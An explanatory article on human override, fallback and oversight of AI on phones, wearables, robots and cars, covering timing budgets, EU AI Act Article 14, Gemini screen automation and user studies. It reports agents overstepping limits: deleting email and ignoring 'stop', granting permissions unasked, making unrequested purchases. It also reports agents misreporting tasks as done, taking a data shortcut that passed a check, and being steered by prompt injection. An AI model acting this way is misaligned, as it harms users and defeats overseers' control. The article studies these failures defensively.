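# Human override and fallback control for AI on phones, wearables, robots and vehicles

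## What an override is and how much time it needs

A human override is any act by which a person stops, blocks, corrects or replaces what an automated device is doing or is about to do. Examples include braking in a car that steers itself and tapping "cancel" on a watch that is about to call an ambulance. A fallback is what the device does, or who takes charge, when normal automatic operation cannot continue. Designers need both because the person may never act.

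Edge devices, such as phones, watches, insulin pumps, robots and cars, sense and act where their user is, even if some of their software runs on a distant server. Some use large neural networks, while others, including several medical devices, follow fixed rules that engineers wrote by hand. The problem of getting a person to act in time is much the same for both.

Much of the older thinking about overrides comes from control rooms and cockpits, where trained people sit in front of the instruments and supervising them is the job. Almost none of this is true of edge devices. A watch has room for a short sentence and two buttons, so it can show little about why it is acting. If part of the software, or the helper who might step in, depends on a mobile connection, a tunnel can cut off access. Alarms, sensors and radios all draw on one battery, so when it runs out, the alarms stop working too.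 A car on a motorway covers about 30 metres each second, which leaves little time for a second look at a screen. The user bought the device in a shop and has had no training, and when the alert comes she may be asleep, carrying shopping, watching a film or, in some medical cases, unconscious.

### Four forms of override

| Form | What the person does | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Approves an action before it happens | Nothing: the device waits |
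| Veto window | Cancels an action within a fixed period | The device carries out the action when the period ends |
| Takeover | Takes direct control of the device | It depends on the fallback: the device may carry on, keep sounding an alarm, drop to a simpler mode, or bring itself to a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stopped car |
| Stop | Halts the device | The device carries on |

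The forms differ most in what happens when the user doesn't respond. Confirmation suits actions such as payments, where a mistake does more harm than a delay. If the user ignores the prompt, the action doesn't happen, and usually they lose only some time. With a veto window, the action goes ahead unless the user cancels it. This suits actions that people may be unable to approve when they most need them, such as an emergency call after fainting. The drawback is that a false alarm goes through whenever the user misses the countdown. A longer window lets users cancel more false alarms but delays help in real emergencies.

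Takeover demands the most from the person, who has to steer, dose or manoeuvre rather than just answer yes or no. The person can start it on their own initiative or in response to a takeover request, which is the device's signal to take control. Takeover time runs from that signal to the person's first deliberate control input. If the device cannot reach a minimal risk condition by itself, the person is the only safeguard.

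The value of a stop depends on the state in which it leaves the device. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial control, recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap. Its counterexample was an aircraft in flight, which somebody or something has to stabilise.

Engineers also distinguish a person who must approve each action ("in the loop") from one who watches and steps in only when necessary ("on the loop"). *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes this distinction more precise using the oracle machine, an idea from computability theory. An oracle machine is a program that at certain points sends a question to an outside source, in this case the person, and continues with the answer it receives. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different final outputs. An emergency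 stop, which ends the run with no output, does not count as a different output.

Three arrangements follow from these definitions. In "trivial monitoring", the program sends the person no real queries, and the person can only let it finish or halt it. In "endpoint action", it sends exactly one, and the person's answer becomes the output. In "involved interaction", it sends more than one, possibly without limit. The paper's example is a route planner. A driver who can take or refuse a single suggested route is a trivial monitor, a driver who picks from several labelled routes performs an endpoint action, and a driver who plans the whole trip through repeated exchanges with the program has an involved interaction.

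On these definitions a yes-or-no prompt falls into the same class as a stop button, since in both cases the person can end the action but cannot change it. Asking for approval therefore does not make somebody a participant. The scheme leaves out time, which matters a great deal on edge devices because a moving robot keeps moving if the person does nothing, whereas an ignored prompt leads to no action. Chiodo and colleagues see the greatest potential for safety in involved interaction, because the person gets more chances to catch an error before the end. But every extra query takes seconds, so the advice fits a phone agent planning a holiday far better than a car approaching a closed lane.

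### The timing condition

An override helps only if it takes effect before the harm does. The time budget is the time between the first sign that a person is needed and the moment when acting no longer helps, and four durations have to fit inside it:

time to notice + time to understand + time to act + time for the device to respond ≤ time budget

In an invented example, a delivery robot has misread a kerb as flat ground and will tip over it in 4 seconds. It beeps at once. Its owner needs 1.5 seconds to look up from her phone, 1 second to see what is wrong and 0.8 seconds to reach the stop button, and the robot needs 0.5 seconds to come to rest. The total is 3.8 seconds, so the override works with 0.2 seconds to spare. If the beep comes half a second later, the override fails even though the owner reacts just as quickly. The available time starts at the first sign of trouble, so a slow sensor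 or server uses up some of it before the person knows anything has happened.

How much a designer can expect of a person therefore depends on how fast a failure develops. Bainbridge considered manual shutdown usable if the operator can leave the process alone for several minutes while working out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, operators can "buy time" with responses they have practised until they are automatic, which takes frequent training on a realistic simulator. For failures that happen within a few seconds and without earlier warning, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary whatever it cost. If engineers could not build one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. On many edge devices, failures develop within seconds, and users have not practised any response.

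Makers and researchers often report an average response time, and the average misleads. Here is a second invented example. Suppose that the human part of the response (noticing, understanding and acting together) follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that the logarithm of the time follows the ordinary bell curve. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and the standard deviation of the logarithm 0.6. The mean is then 2.5 × exp(0.6² / 2), or about 3.0 seconds. The share of people who need longer than a time t is

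1 − Φ( ln(t / 2.5) / 0.6 )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For t = 5 seconds that gives about 12%, and for t = 10 seconds about 1%. A designer who allows 5 seconds for the human part has left two full seconds beyond the mean and still loses about one person in eight.

The spread of response times can matter as much as the typical value. If the median stays at 2.5 seconds but the log standard deviation rises to 0.9, as might happen if some users are attentive and others are in the next room, the mean rises only to about 3.7 seconds, but 22% of users now need more than 5 seconds and 6% need more than 10. Real response times, such as drivers' measured takeover times, tend to have this long right-hand tail. Even a lognormal curve makes the device look better than it is in one way, because it assigns everybody a finite response time when some people never respond.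 An average over those who did respond also leaves these people out. The useful figure is the share of all alerts, including unanswered ones, in which somebody acted within the time budget.

### Why watching is hard

Of the four durations, the time to notice a problem and the time to understand it are the hardest to keep short when the person has only been watching. Bainbridge explains that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate what they can, leaving the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate and the job of checking that the automation works. Citing vigilance research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore detect problems, and somebody then has to notice when the alarm fails. Making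 the operator keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

Someone who has only been watching an automated process also lacks the understanding that comes from controlling it by hand. A person in manual control keeps a running picture of the process's present state and what it will do next, which Bainbridge called working storage and later researchers call situation awareness. This picture takes time to build. Operators of manual plants might come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has only been watching and must act at once therefore acts on very little information. Her manual skill has also faded, and she needs more of it than normal because something unusual is happening. The automation can also hide the problem, because a controller that compensates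 for a growing fault keeps the readings steady until it can no longer compensate. Bainbridge concluded that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

Bainbridge bases her argument on other people's studies, and the half-hour figure comes from visual vigilance tasks, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly a driver's or a patient's attention drifts. The mechanisms she describes are not specific to industrial plants, though, and they are harder to counter in consumer devices. She recommended a period of hands-on control in each shift, simulator practice and better analysis of alarms, but people who buy a watch don't get simulator training. She also observed that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training.

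Automation bias and alarm fatigue can delay or prevent an override. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system does or proposes without enough checking. It leads to errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong output. Alarm fatigue means slower or missing responses to alarms after many that needed no action. This habit can be reasonable. Suppose a watch raises one false alarm a week and its wearer has one real emergency in two years. Then 104 out of 105 alarms need no action, and dismissing an alarm unread is nearly always right.

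The designer cannot prevent both habits by adjusting the alarm's threshold. A more sensitive alarm gives earlier warning, and so a larger time budget, but it also gives more false alarms. When a less sensitive alarm goes off, the danger is more likely to be real, but the person comes to treat its silence as proof that all is well.

### Four conditions of effective oversight

An override needs more than a button. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, lists four conditions for overseeing an AI agent, a program that turns a user's goal into a plan and carries it out. The person needs adequate knowledge of what the system can and cannot do, sufficient observation of what it is doing, meaningful control over its behaviour, and a means of timely intervention when it fails. Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button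 does not help somebody who cannot tell what the agent has done or when to press it. In the systems Passi and Singh observed, builders mostly supplied means of intervention and sometimes control, but neglected knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

The primer's evidence comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off, averaging first for each fly and then across the group. The agent instead used one fly to represent the group. By luck, that fly was close to the group average, so the result passed the check, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps. The primer also cites a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages,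 totaling 7,230 words, to answer one geography question. To check the answer, a user would have had to read something as long as a research paper.

The scientists in the laboratory were experts who examined the runs afterwards, at their own pace. A phone user with a small screen and something else to do is in a weaker position. The finding applies less well to machines that move. When a robot arm heads towards somebody's hand, people can see the failure without a log. Software that acts out of sight is hard to override because people can't easily observe what it does, whereas with a car or a robot they more often lack time.

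The four conditions are linked to the timing condition because knowledge and observation shorten the time a person needs to notice and understand a problem, and good controls shorten the time to act. A person who approves an agent's mistake had the control and the time to stop it but lacked one of the other conditions. Passi and Singh also repeat Bainbridge's point, made four decades earlier about industrial plants, that a highly reliable system can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one because its user grows complacent.

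### The legal duty and Green's objection

European law turns part of this into an obligation. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, sets requirements for systems that it classes as high-risk, and the current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page deals with human oversight. Providers must design such a system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use, with measures in proportion to its risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

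- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or interrupt the system through a "stop" button or a similar procedure that lets it come to a halt in a safe state.

The closing words of the last item matter for anything that moves, since a halt in the fast lane would not satisfy them.

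The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same two dates. A model whose first unit lawfully reached the market before the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the requirements, as long as its design does not change significantly.

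Article 14 also applies less widely than its wording suggests. The same regulation moved machinery, which includes many robots, to the part of Annex I where the Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must add equivalent rules to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Motor vehicles were always in that part of the annex, while medical devices remain under the Act's own requirements. For products, high-risk status often depends on whether the AI is a safety component, and the regulation's recitals exclude functions that serve only user assistance or convenience. Most phone agents will probably fall outside Article 14 for that reason, unless they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III.

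Ben Green doubts that duties of this kind work. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he surveyed 41 policies, including the draft AI Act, and found two flaws. First, the policies rely on people to oversee an algorithm's decisions, which the evidence suggests they mostly cannot do. Second, the policies therefore legitimize faulty algorithms by creating a false sense of security and letting vendors and agencies escape blame for failures. Passi and Singh similarly worry that users of agents can become "moral crumple zones", better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. Green would shift the burden to institutions by requiring an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would review the case before adoption.

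The best reply is that Article 14 requires a person to be able to oversee the system, so merely having someone present does not satisfy it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a preprint on the enforcement of oversight duties, reads the article this way and cites the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification. Under those guidelines, adding a person who cannot in fact overturn the output does not take a system out of the high-risk class. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) also supports this reading. It lists conditions for effective oversight, including causal power over the system, access to the relevant knowledge and fitting intentions, and finds much of this in the Act's requirements for override, interruption, competence and training. On this view, evidence that people cannot oversee a given system shows that the system breaks the law rather than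 that the law is useless.

The reply is partly convincing for edge devices, because the user often has a narrower task than Green had in mind. Pressing a button to show that they are conscious is much easier than judging whether a risk score is fair, and a maker can time people to find out how many manage it. Green concedes that some improvement in oversight is possible, and such a test fits his demand for evidence well.

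But Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of people who must succeed, and no time limit, and being aware of automation bias does not remove it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concedes that the provision on automation bias can fail in the way its drafters foresaw. Private households also lack the competent, trained staff that deployers are expected to assign under the Act. Green's objection therefore seems right wherever a maker relies on a button but has never measured how many people press it in time. The objection is much weaker where the maker has measured this and built a fallback for people who do not press it in time.

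## How phone agents hand control to their users

A phone agent is a program that carries out a request by operating other apps, usually by reading screenshots and then tapping, swiping and typing. Most of its mistakes do no harm until the last step. For example, entering the wrong street in a taxi app does no harm until the agent orders the taxi. Makers have therefore relied mainly on asking users to confirm the last step, and have given them a stop button and a way to take over during earlier steps.

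Google announced screen automation for its Gemini assistant in February 2026, as a beta feature for the Pixel 10 and Samsung's Galaxy S26 (*Let Gemini handle your multi-step daily tasks on Android*, 2026). It started in March with six apps for rides, food and coffee, according to *Google’s hidden list of 134 apps that support Gemini task automation* (Siddiqui, 2026).

### What runs on the phone and what does not

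Gemini operates apps in a "virtual phone environment" on the device, a second screen that the user sees only if she opens it. In the process described in Google's developer guide, *Android Computer Control*, an assistant preinstalled by the phone's maker requests a session for up to six apps. Android then shows the user a permission dialog and, if she agrees, runs the apps on a virtual display in the background. The assistant takes a screenshot, works out the next action, sends a simulated tap, swipe or text input, and repeats. Developers don't have to change their apps for this to work.

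The taxi app runs on the phone, but a model in the cloud chooses the taps. Li writes in *Gemini automation on Pixel 10, S26 can book rides and place orders* that what happens on the virtual screen "is processed in the cloud", and 9to5Google also described cloud-based processing when the feature reached the Pixel 10. If the connection drops, the agent should stop receiving instructions and stop tapping, which is harmless if nothing has been ordered yet.

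Google's privacy page, updated in August, tells users not to enter login or payment details in the chat (Google, 2026). It also says that the screenshots can include anything visible in the app, and that trained reviewers look at screenshots if the user's "Keep Activity" setting is on.

### One ride booking from prompt to payment

Suppose a user holds down the power button and says "Book a ride to the airport." The steps below follow a June 2026 version of Google's help page for the feature, *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*.

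The user first has to give permission. A setting for screen automation offers "Always allow", "Ask every time" and "Do not allow", and 9to5Google found that "Ask every time" was the default in an early Android beta. When Karandeep Singh reviewed the feature in *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10* (2026), he also got a pop-up for each app that Gemini tried to use.

Gemini may then ask for missing details and, "if needed", show a plan of action. The user can approve the plan or type a correction. Misunderstandings are easy to fix at this point because Gemini hasn't acted yet. The option to type a correction also gives the user more influence than a yes-or-no prompt would.

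Once the agent starts a task, it continues in the background even if the user closes the chat. If it is booking a taxi, for example, tapping "View progress" in the notification opens a smaller view of the taxi app, with a line of text such as "Setting the pickup time" above it. If the user returns to another app, a small marker that they cannot dismiss stays at the top of the screen, according to Google's security post *Android's Agentic Future*. The user can stop the task with one tap on "Stop task" in the notification, or with two taps from the chat, on "Stop response" and then "Stop task". "Take control" lets the user operate the virtual screen by hand.

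Gemini can also interrupt itself. Google says it aims for Gemini to ask before it messages the driver or changes a delivery address. Gemini may also pause and ask the user to take control when the app requires a password, payment details, a sign-in or a new account, and again to finalise the transaction. The user then checks the ride and presses the button to book it.

| Point in the task | Who starts it | If the user does nothing |
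|---|---|---|
| Permission | Android | The task does not start |
| Plan review | Gemini, if needed | The task waits |
| "View progress" | The user | Gemini carries on |
| "Stop task" | The user | Gemini carries on |
| "Take control" | The user | Gemini carries on |
| Confirmation of a message or new address | Gemini | The task waits, provided that Gemini asked |
| Handover for passwords and sign-in | Gemini | The task waits, provided that Gemini paused |
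| Final booking | Gemini | No ride; in a shopping app, items may stay in the cart |

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if it appears. Android itself produces the permission dialog, regardless of the model's assessment, but the later prompts depend on Gemini detecting that it has reached a sensitive step. Google writes in the developer guide that the assistant "can" hand control to the user, and it describes no type of button that Android prevents the assistant from pressing.

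### What Google promises and what it warns of

Google states on its shop page *Task Assistance with Gemini* that Gemini "never spends your money" until the user has reviewed the details and tapped to confirm. Android Authority's *Google Gemini’s task automation is finally live on the Galaxy S26* similarly reported in March that Google does not let Gemini press the final "pay" button.

Google is more cautious on its help page, where it lists completing a purchase "without your permission" among the mistakes Gemini might make, along with tapping the wrong button and reporting a task as done when it isn't. It also warns of prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in an email, a web page or an app's content. These could lead the agent to place an order without confirmation, change the delivery address or send messages. In its security post, Google says Gemini "is designed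 to" require confirmation before purchases. That seems the most accurate of the descriptions, since it states an intention without ruling out failure. Google gives no failure rate in any of them.

Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does during a task, including unexpected purchases, and that monitoring is "the most important way to protect against risk". It says they should watch especially closely where a mistake could be a problem, and should not use the feature in emergencies or for sensitive information.

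This advice is hard to reconcile with the reason for having the feature. In the February announcement, Google presented background work as a way to let people keep using their phones, and put "Supervise closely, interrupt when needed" in a footnote. Brooks (2026), in *A smarter, more proactive Android with Gemini Intelligence*, promised that Gemini would handle the logistics "while you stay in the moment". The shop page suggests calling a car without interrupting a conversation. People who use the feature this way are not monitoring it, and watching every tap may take as much effort as booking the ride themselves.

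Monitoring would also be a weak defence against the worst error on Google's list. If Gemini went on to press "order" unasked, the first sign might be the checkout page, and the unwanted tap could follow a moment later. Before then, a user in another app would have to notice something wrong, open the live view, read a reduced picture of the screen and find "Stop task". She has much more time to catch a wrong item in the cart, because the cart stays as it is until she returns. Nearly all of the protection therefore comes from the pause before payment.

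In the trials that journalists have described, the pause worked. Siddiqui asked for a dish from a nearby restaurant through the delivery app Zomato. Gemini got past a screen about dark mode, found the restaurant, chose the right portion, added the dish and a free dessert to the cart, and then stopped so that he could pay. Singh got a correct list of Uber options and prices for a trip to the airport, but his grocery and coffee orders took some back-and-forth. According to Le Goff's summary of Singh's test in *Pixel 10*, Gemini was meant to repeat one coffee but reproduced the whole earlier order. A person who reads the checkout page will catch this mistake. The next section looks at experiments on whether people read such pages.

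Le Goff rightly adds that one reviewer's experience gives no general success rate. A few successful orders are especially weak evidence about rare failures. If an agent completes 10 independent orders without an unwanted purchase, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 26% at the 95% confidence level, because an agent with that failure rate would pass all 10 about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Testers would need roughly 3,000 orders without a failure to show that the rate is below one in a thousand.

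### What changed during 2026

The feature has spread quickly. Siddiqui found that the list of permitted apps Google sends to phones had 114 entries by 12 November, and that a test version of Android had 20 more. Each entry includes the app's signing certificate, so an imitation of a listed app does not qualify. Google announced the feature's expansion to more devices in *Gemini Intelligence* (Thirumalai, 2026). *Google's Gemini can now use food and ride apps* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the same announcement extended task automation to the UK, India and Japan, and made Motorola the third phone maker in the programme after Google and Samsung.

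The list now includes work apps such as Outlook, Teams and Slack, although Siddiqui found that a listed app does not always work yet. These apps would depend more on the model's judgement about when to pause, because sending an email has no step as obvious as the payment page at the end of a food order. The "send" button looks like many harmless buttons, and a message to the wrong colleague may do more damage than an unwanted food order.

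It is less clear whether users can still take over a task themselves. In February, McCullough (2026) promised in *The Intelligent OS* that users could switch to manual control "at any point", and Google repeated in August that they could take control manually. But Le Goff reports that, according to Google's help pages in late November, Pixel 10 owners could stop a task but not take it over. Singh, writing about a Pixel 10 on the same day as Le Goff, describes both options. If Le Goff is right, an owner who sees Gemini choose the wrong terminal has to stop the task and start again, or wait and correct the booking in the app.

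In the security post, Google also promised a setting to switch automation on for individual apps, and a privacy screen showing which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. That record would help a user find out what went wrong once a task is over, but it wouldn't help her while the task is running.

When an app has a direct connection to Gemini, the assistant uses that instead of automating the screen. This probably prevents some mistakes, since there are no buttons to misread, but it also leaves the user no app screen to watch.

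### Training an agent to ask

A phone agent that uses its own judgement to call for help has to learn when to call. *InquireMobile* (Ai, Bu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a training problem. Its agent can take nine actions. Most are ordinary ones such as clicking and swiping, but `call_user` asks the user a question and waits.

To find moments that call for a question, the team at the Chinese company Alibaba collected about 80,000 screenshots from aimless use of real Huawei and Xiaomi phones. Annotators picked out 975 where an agent should involve the user, such as logins, payments, file deletions, permission requests and pop-ups that leave the next step unclear. They wrote a plausible task for each screenshot, then checked and corrected a language model's drafts of the question and the reason for asking it. Another 3,000 examples of ordinary phone use that needed no question kept the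 agent from losing its general skills.

Training had two stages. A small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, first learned to imitate the annotated answers. It then practised by reinforcement learning, in which it produced four answers to each example and received a score for each:

R = R_F + R_T + R_A

R_F is 1 if the answer is in the right format and −1 otherwise. R_T is 1 if the type of action is correct and 0 otherwise. R_A scores the action's details. A click scores 1 if it lands on the right element, and a question scores between 0 and 1 depending on how closely its wording matches the annotators'. Training makes the model more likely to produce answers that score above their group's average.

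In a hypothetical case, the screen shows a payment and the correct action is to ask the user. One of the agent's four answers asks, and it scores 1 for valid format, 1 for the correct action and 0.4 for its wording, or 2.4 in total. The other three press "Pay" and score 1 each for valid format. The average is 1.35, so training makes asking more likely and paying less likely. However, the formula does not account for the stakes, so the agent loses no more reward for failing to ask before a large payment than for failing to ask about an advertisement.

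Ai and colleagues tested the trained agent on 190 instructions, half in Chinese and half in English, using an emulator and two real phones. They wrote every instruction so that the agent would need a person at some point. Training clearly helped. The trained agent asked the right question at the right time in 52.6% of cases (about 100), while the best of the other agents did so in 5.8% (11).

It also completed only 7.9% of the tasks, so it was a poor phone agent in other respects. The paper compares it with small models of the same period and gives no rate of correct questions for the larger commercial models it tested, such as GPT-4o. Current agents may do far better. Even with newer models, though, the test could not show how often an agent would interrupt its user needlessly in ordinary use, because every instruction called for a question and none of the three main measures counts needless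 ones. Many needless questions would risk a form of alarm fatigue.

Among other research systems, VeriOS has an ASK action similar to `call_user`, and the iMy privacy contract uses permission requests. MobileGrail checks the agent's actions with a guardrail small enough to run on the device. A guardrail on the phone can keep working without a connection. If it is also separate from the model that chooses the taps, a misreading by that model won't necessarily disable it.

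### Agents that tap "Allow"

Permission pop-ups are an older safeguard. When an app requests the user's location or contacts, the phone interrupts and waits for a tap. Designers assumed that a person would make that tap, but a phone agent can make it too. Researchers reported in August 2026 that agents tap "Allow" on such pop-ups to finish a task.

An agent can tap through a permission request without intending to get around a rule. The pop-up covers a button the agent needs, and one tap clears it. Gemini did something similar, but harmless, when it found its way out of the dark-mode screen in Siddiqui's test. Ai and colleagues include permission requests among the screens on which an agent should stop and ask, but an agent can follow that rule only if it distinguishes a request for consent from an ordinary interruption.

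When the agent grants a permission, the user may never learn that it was requested. The phone records consent and the app gets the data, all as the engineers intended, but no person has taken part. This is worse than a user tapping "Allow" out of habit, since that user at least had a chance to refuse.

Android's dialog for screen automation should be fairly safe from being tapped by the assistant itself, because it appears before the assistant has a session in which to tap anything. The risk is greater for pop-ups that appear later, inside apps the agent is already operating. The phone's software could show those on the user's own screen, out of the agent's reach, or require something a simulated tap cannot supply, such as a fingerprint. Either would return the decision to the user without relying on the agent to leave the pop-up alone, but would interrupt the user more often.

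### A stop in the chat and a stop outside the model

In another incident in 2026, a safety researcher told an open-source agent to confirm before acting. It deleted her email anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

A language model receives instructions of this kind as text. "Confirm before acting" makes the model more likely to ask first, but it does not block any action, and the model can lose track of the instruction or give more weight to the task. A typed "stop" has the same weakness and is also delayed, because the program has to pass the message to the model, which then has to read it and respond by halting. If the agent has already issued a command that deletes a batch of messages, the model may not receive the "stop" until the deletion is finished.

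Software outside the model can stop an agent by ending its process, withdrawing its access to the mailbox or closing the virtual screen it is tapping on. These stops work even if the model does not follow an instruction to stop. Confirmation can also be enforced outside the model. If the mail service blocks all deletions until a person approves them, even an agent that has lost its instructions cannot bypass that check.

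An enforced confirmation protects against unwanted deletions better than an enforced stop does, because it comes before anything is deleted. Suppose an agent deletes five messages a second and its user takes six seconds to notice and press the stop button. Even if the stop works perfectly, the agent will have deleted 30 messages, and whether the user can recover them depends on the mail service.

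Gemini has a "Stop task" button, which is better than having to type a request to stop. Android runs the session and passes on the simulated taps, so it could block them without relying on the model to stop. Google's help page describes what the user presses, but not whether the stop works this way.

An enforced stop must also reach the machine that is doing the work. With screen automation, the apps run on the user's phone. Gemini Agent, a separate Google feature, works in a live web browser and can run tasks on a schedule. Google warns in *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* that a user who is offline when a scheduled task runs may be unable to stop it, and advises against scheduling anything important or sensitive. Industrial machines can have a stop switch that works independently of their software, but a user whose agent runs in a data centre cannot reach such a switch.

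## Whether people catch the mistakes of software agents

An enforced confirmation ensures that the agent asks, but it prevents a mistake only if the person notices the mistake and refuses. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant mistakes in an agent's work and count how many people catch them. Most of these experiments took place in desktop browsers or simulations, so any conclusion about phones is an inference.

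### Approving what nobody requested

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports the experiment that most closely matches the everyday errands phone agents take on. The 113 participants lived in the United States, and none worked in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant, with no real money or data at stake, through the same scripted day of 18 actions. The day included email and calendar jobs in the morning, a trip to the airport in the afternoon and some tidying up in the evening. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were "overreach", meaning they went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language, including any amount or recipient.

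Participants worked under one of three permission systems:

- **Approval of each action** (34 people). The participant allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Automated review** (44 people). A language model had judged each action beforehand. It let eight through and referred ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach.
- **User-written rules** (35 people). Before the day began, the participant chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

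| | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Time spent deciding, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who approved each action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than people under automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Participants allowed nearly all the required actions under every system, so those who blocked more overreach were not simply refusing everything.

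The rules protected people poorly because they settled few decisions in advance. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under rules, participants approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Participants with rules approved 67% of the overreach they saw in prompts, compared with 40% among people asked to approve each action and 46% under automated review.

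Part of that gap may come from who saw the prompts. Participants who distrusted an assistant with private data could choose "never" and see no prompts about it, leaving more willing participants to answer them. This could inflate the approval rate for prompts, but it cannot explain the low blocking rate of 39.6%, which includes everything that "never" rules blocked. Yan's data cannot show why people with rules approved more readily. One guess is that writing a rule made them feel they had already dealt with the risk.

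Approving overreach may not always have been a mistake. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would welcome and between 84% and 100% of participants approved. Without that action, the approval rates fall to 32% for approval of each action, 40% for automated review and 61% for rules, so the pattern remains. A better test is to compare approvals with what people had said they wanted. Before the simulated day, participants had judged some of the same actions in the abstract. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to an overreach action, later set an "ask" rule that covered it, and then got a prompt. They approved the action in 24 of those cases. Some may have changed their minds, since reading bank transactions sounds more reasonable when it is supposed to help with a travel budget, but an observer can't distinguish a change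 of mind from approval without scrutiny.

Alarm fatigue explains these results less well than one might expect. Under automated review, seven of the ten prompts concerned overreach, compared with seven of 18 when people approved each action. If needless prompts had dulled people's attention, those under automated review should have refused more often, yet they refused slightly less often. Participants who approved each action took about 8 seconds per decision, long enough to read a short sentence. Most of them probably read the prompt and found the action acceptable. But an 11-minute session is weak evidence of what happens after months of prompts, and fatigue may matter much more by then.

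The blocking rate understates how well the automated review detected overreach. The model flagged every overreach action, but participants still approved these actions 46% of the time. If the system had refused everything the model flagged, it would have blocked all seven overreach actions, along with three of the 11 required ones. These results come from one model judging 18 scripted actions, so they don't show that automatic refusal would work in general. They do show that the failures in this study occurred when participants answered the prompts.

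Both actions that accessed private information were overreach, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without blocking anything useful, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it. "Ask" was still a sensible choice, because participants did not know what would come up that day, and in the other categories "never" would have stopped required actions too. Yan suggests letting users build narrower rules from their own decisions, such as always allowing messages to one colleague, and giving them a short countdown in which to cancel reversible actions.

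In practice, rules would also sometimes fail, because software can misjudge which of an agent's tools spend money or delete things. In a separate test with 120 tools, Yan's classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked and stopped 4% that it should have let through. The participants' results do not include such errors, because Yan sorted the 18 actions by hand.

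The study cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules, because the three systems differ in several other ways. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules system after the initial random assignment. However, the gap between that system and approval of each action was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among the 94 people assigned at random. Participants reported a similarly high sense of control under all three systems.

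### Mistakes that look like finished work

Yan's prompts described the problem itself, so anyone who read that the assistant was about to buy a lounge pass had all the information needed to refuse. Many agent mistakes are harder to see because the work looks complete but one detail is wrong.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied mistakes of this kind with a coding agent on a desktop computer. The 36 participants all knew at least basic Python, and each used the agent for six short programming tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that failed an automatic check, and one with a silent defect that passed it. A comment explained the failed check. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functionality and that passing it did not guarantee the program met every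 requirement.

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal the error. Testing a charge with an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

| Silent-defect tasks | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Participant did more than the compulsory check | 33 | 32 |
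| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 15 | 20 |
| Noticed the defect | 11 (31%) | 19 (54%) |
| Fixed the defect | 10 (28%) | 18 (51%) |

(One fix in each round came by another route. It counts in the first and last rows but not in the three between them.)

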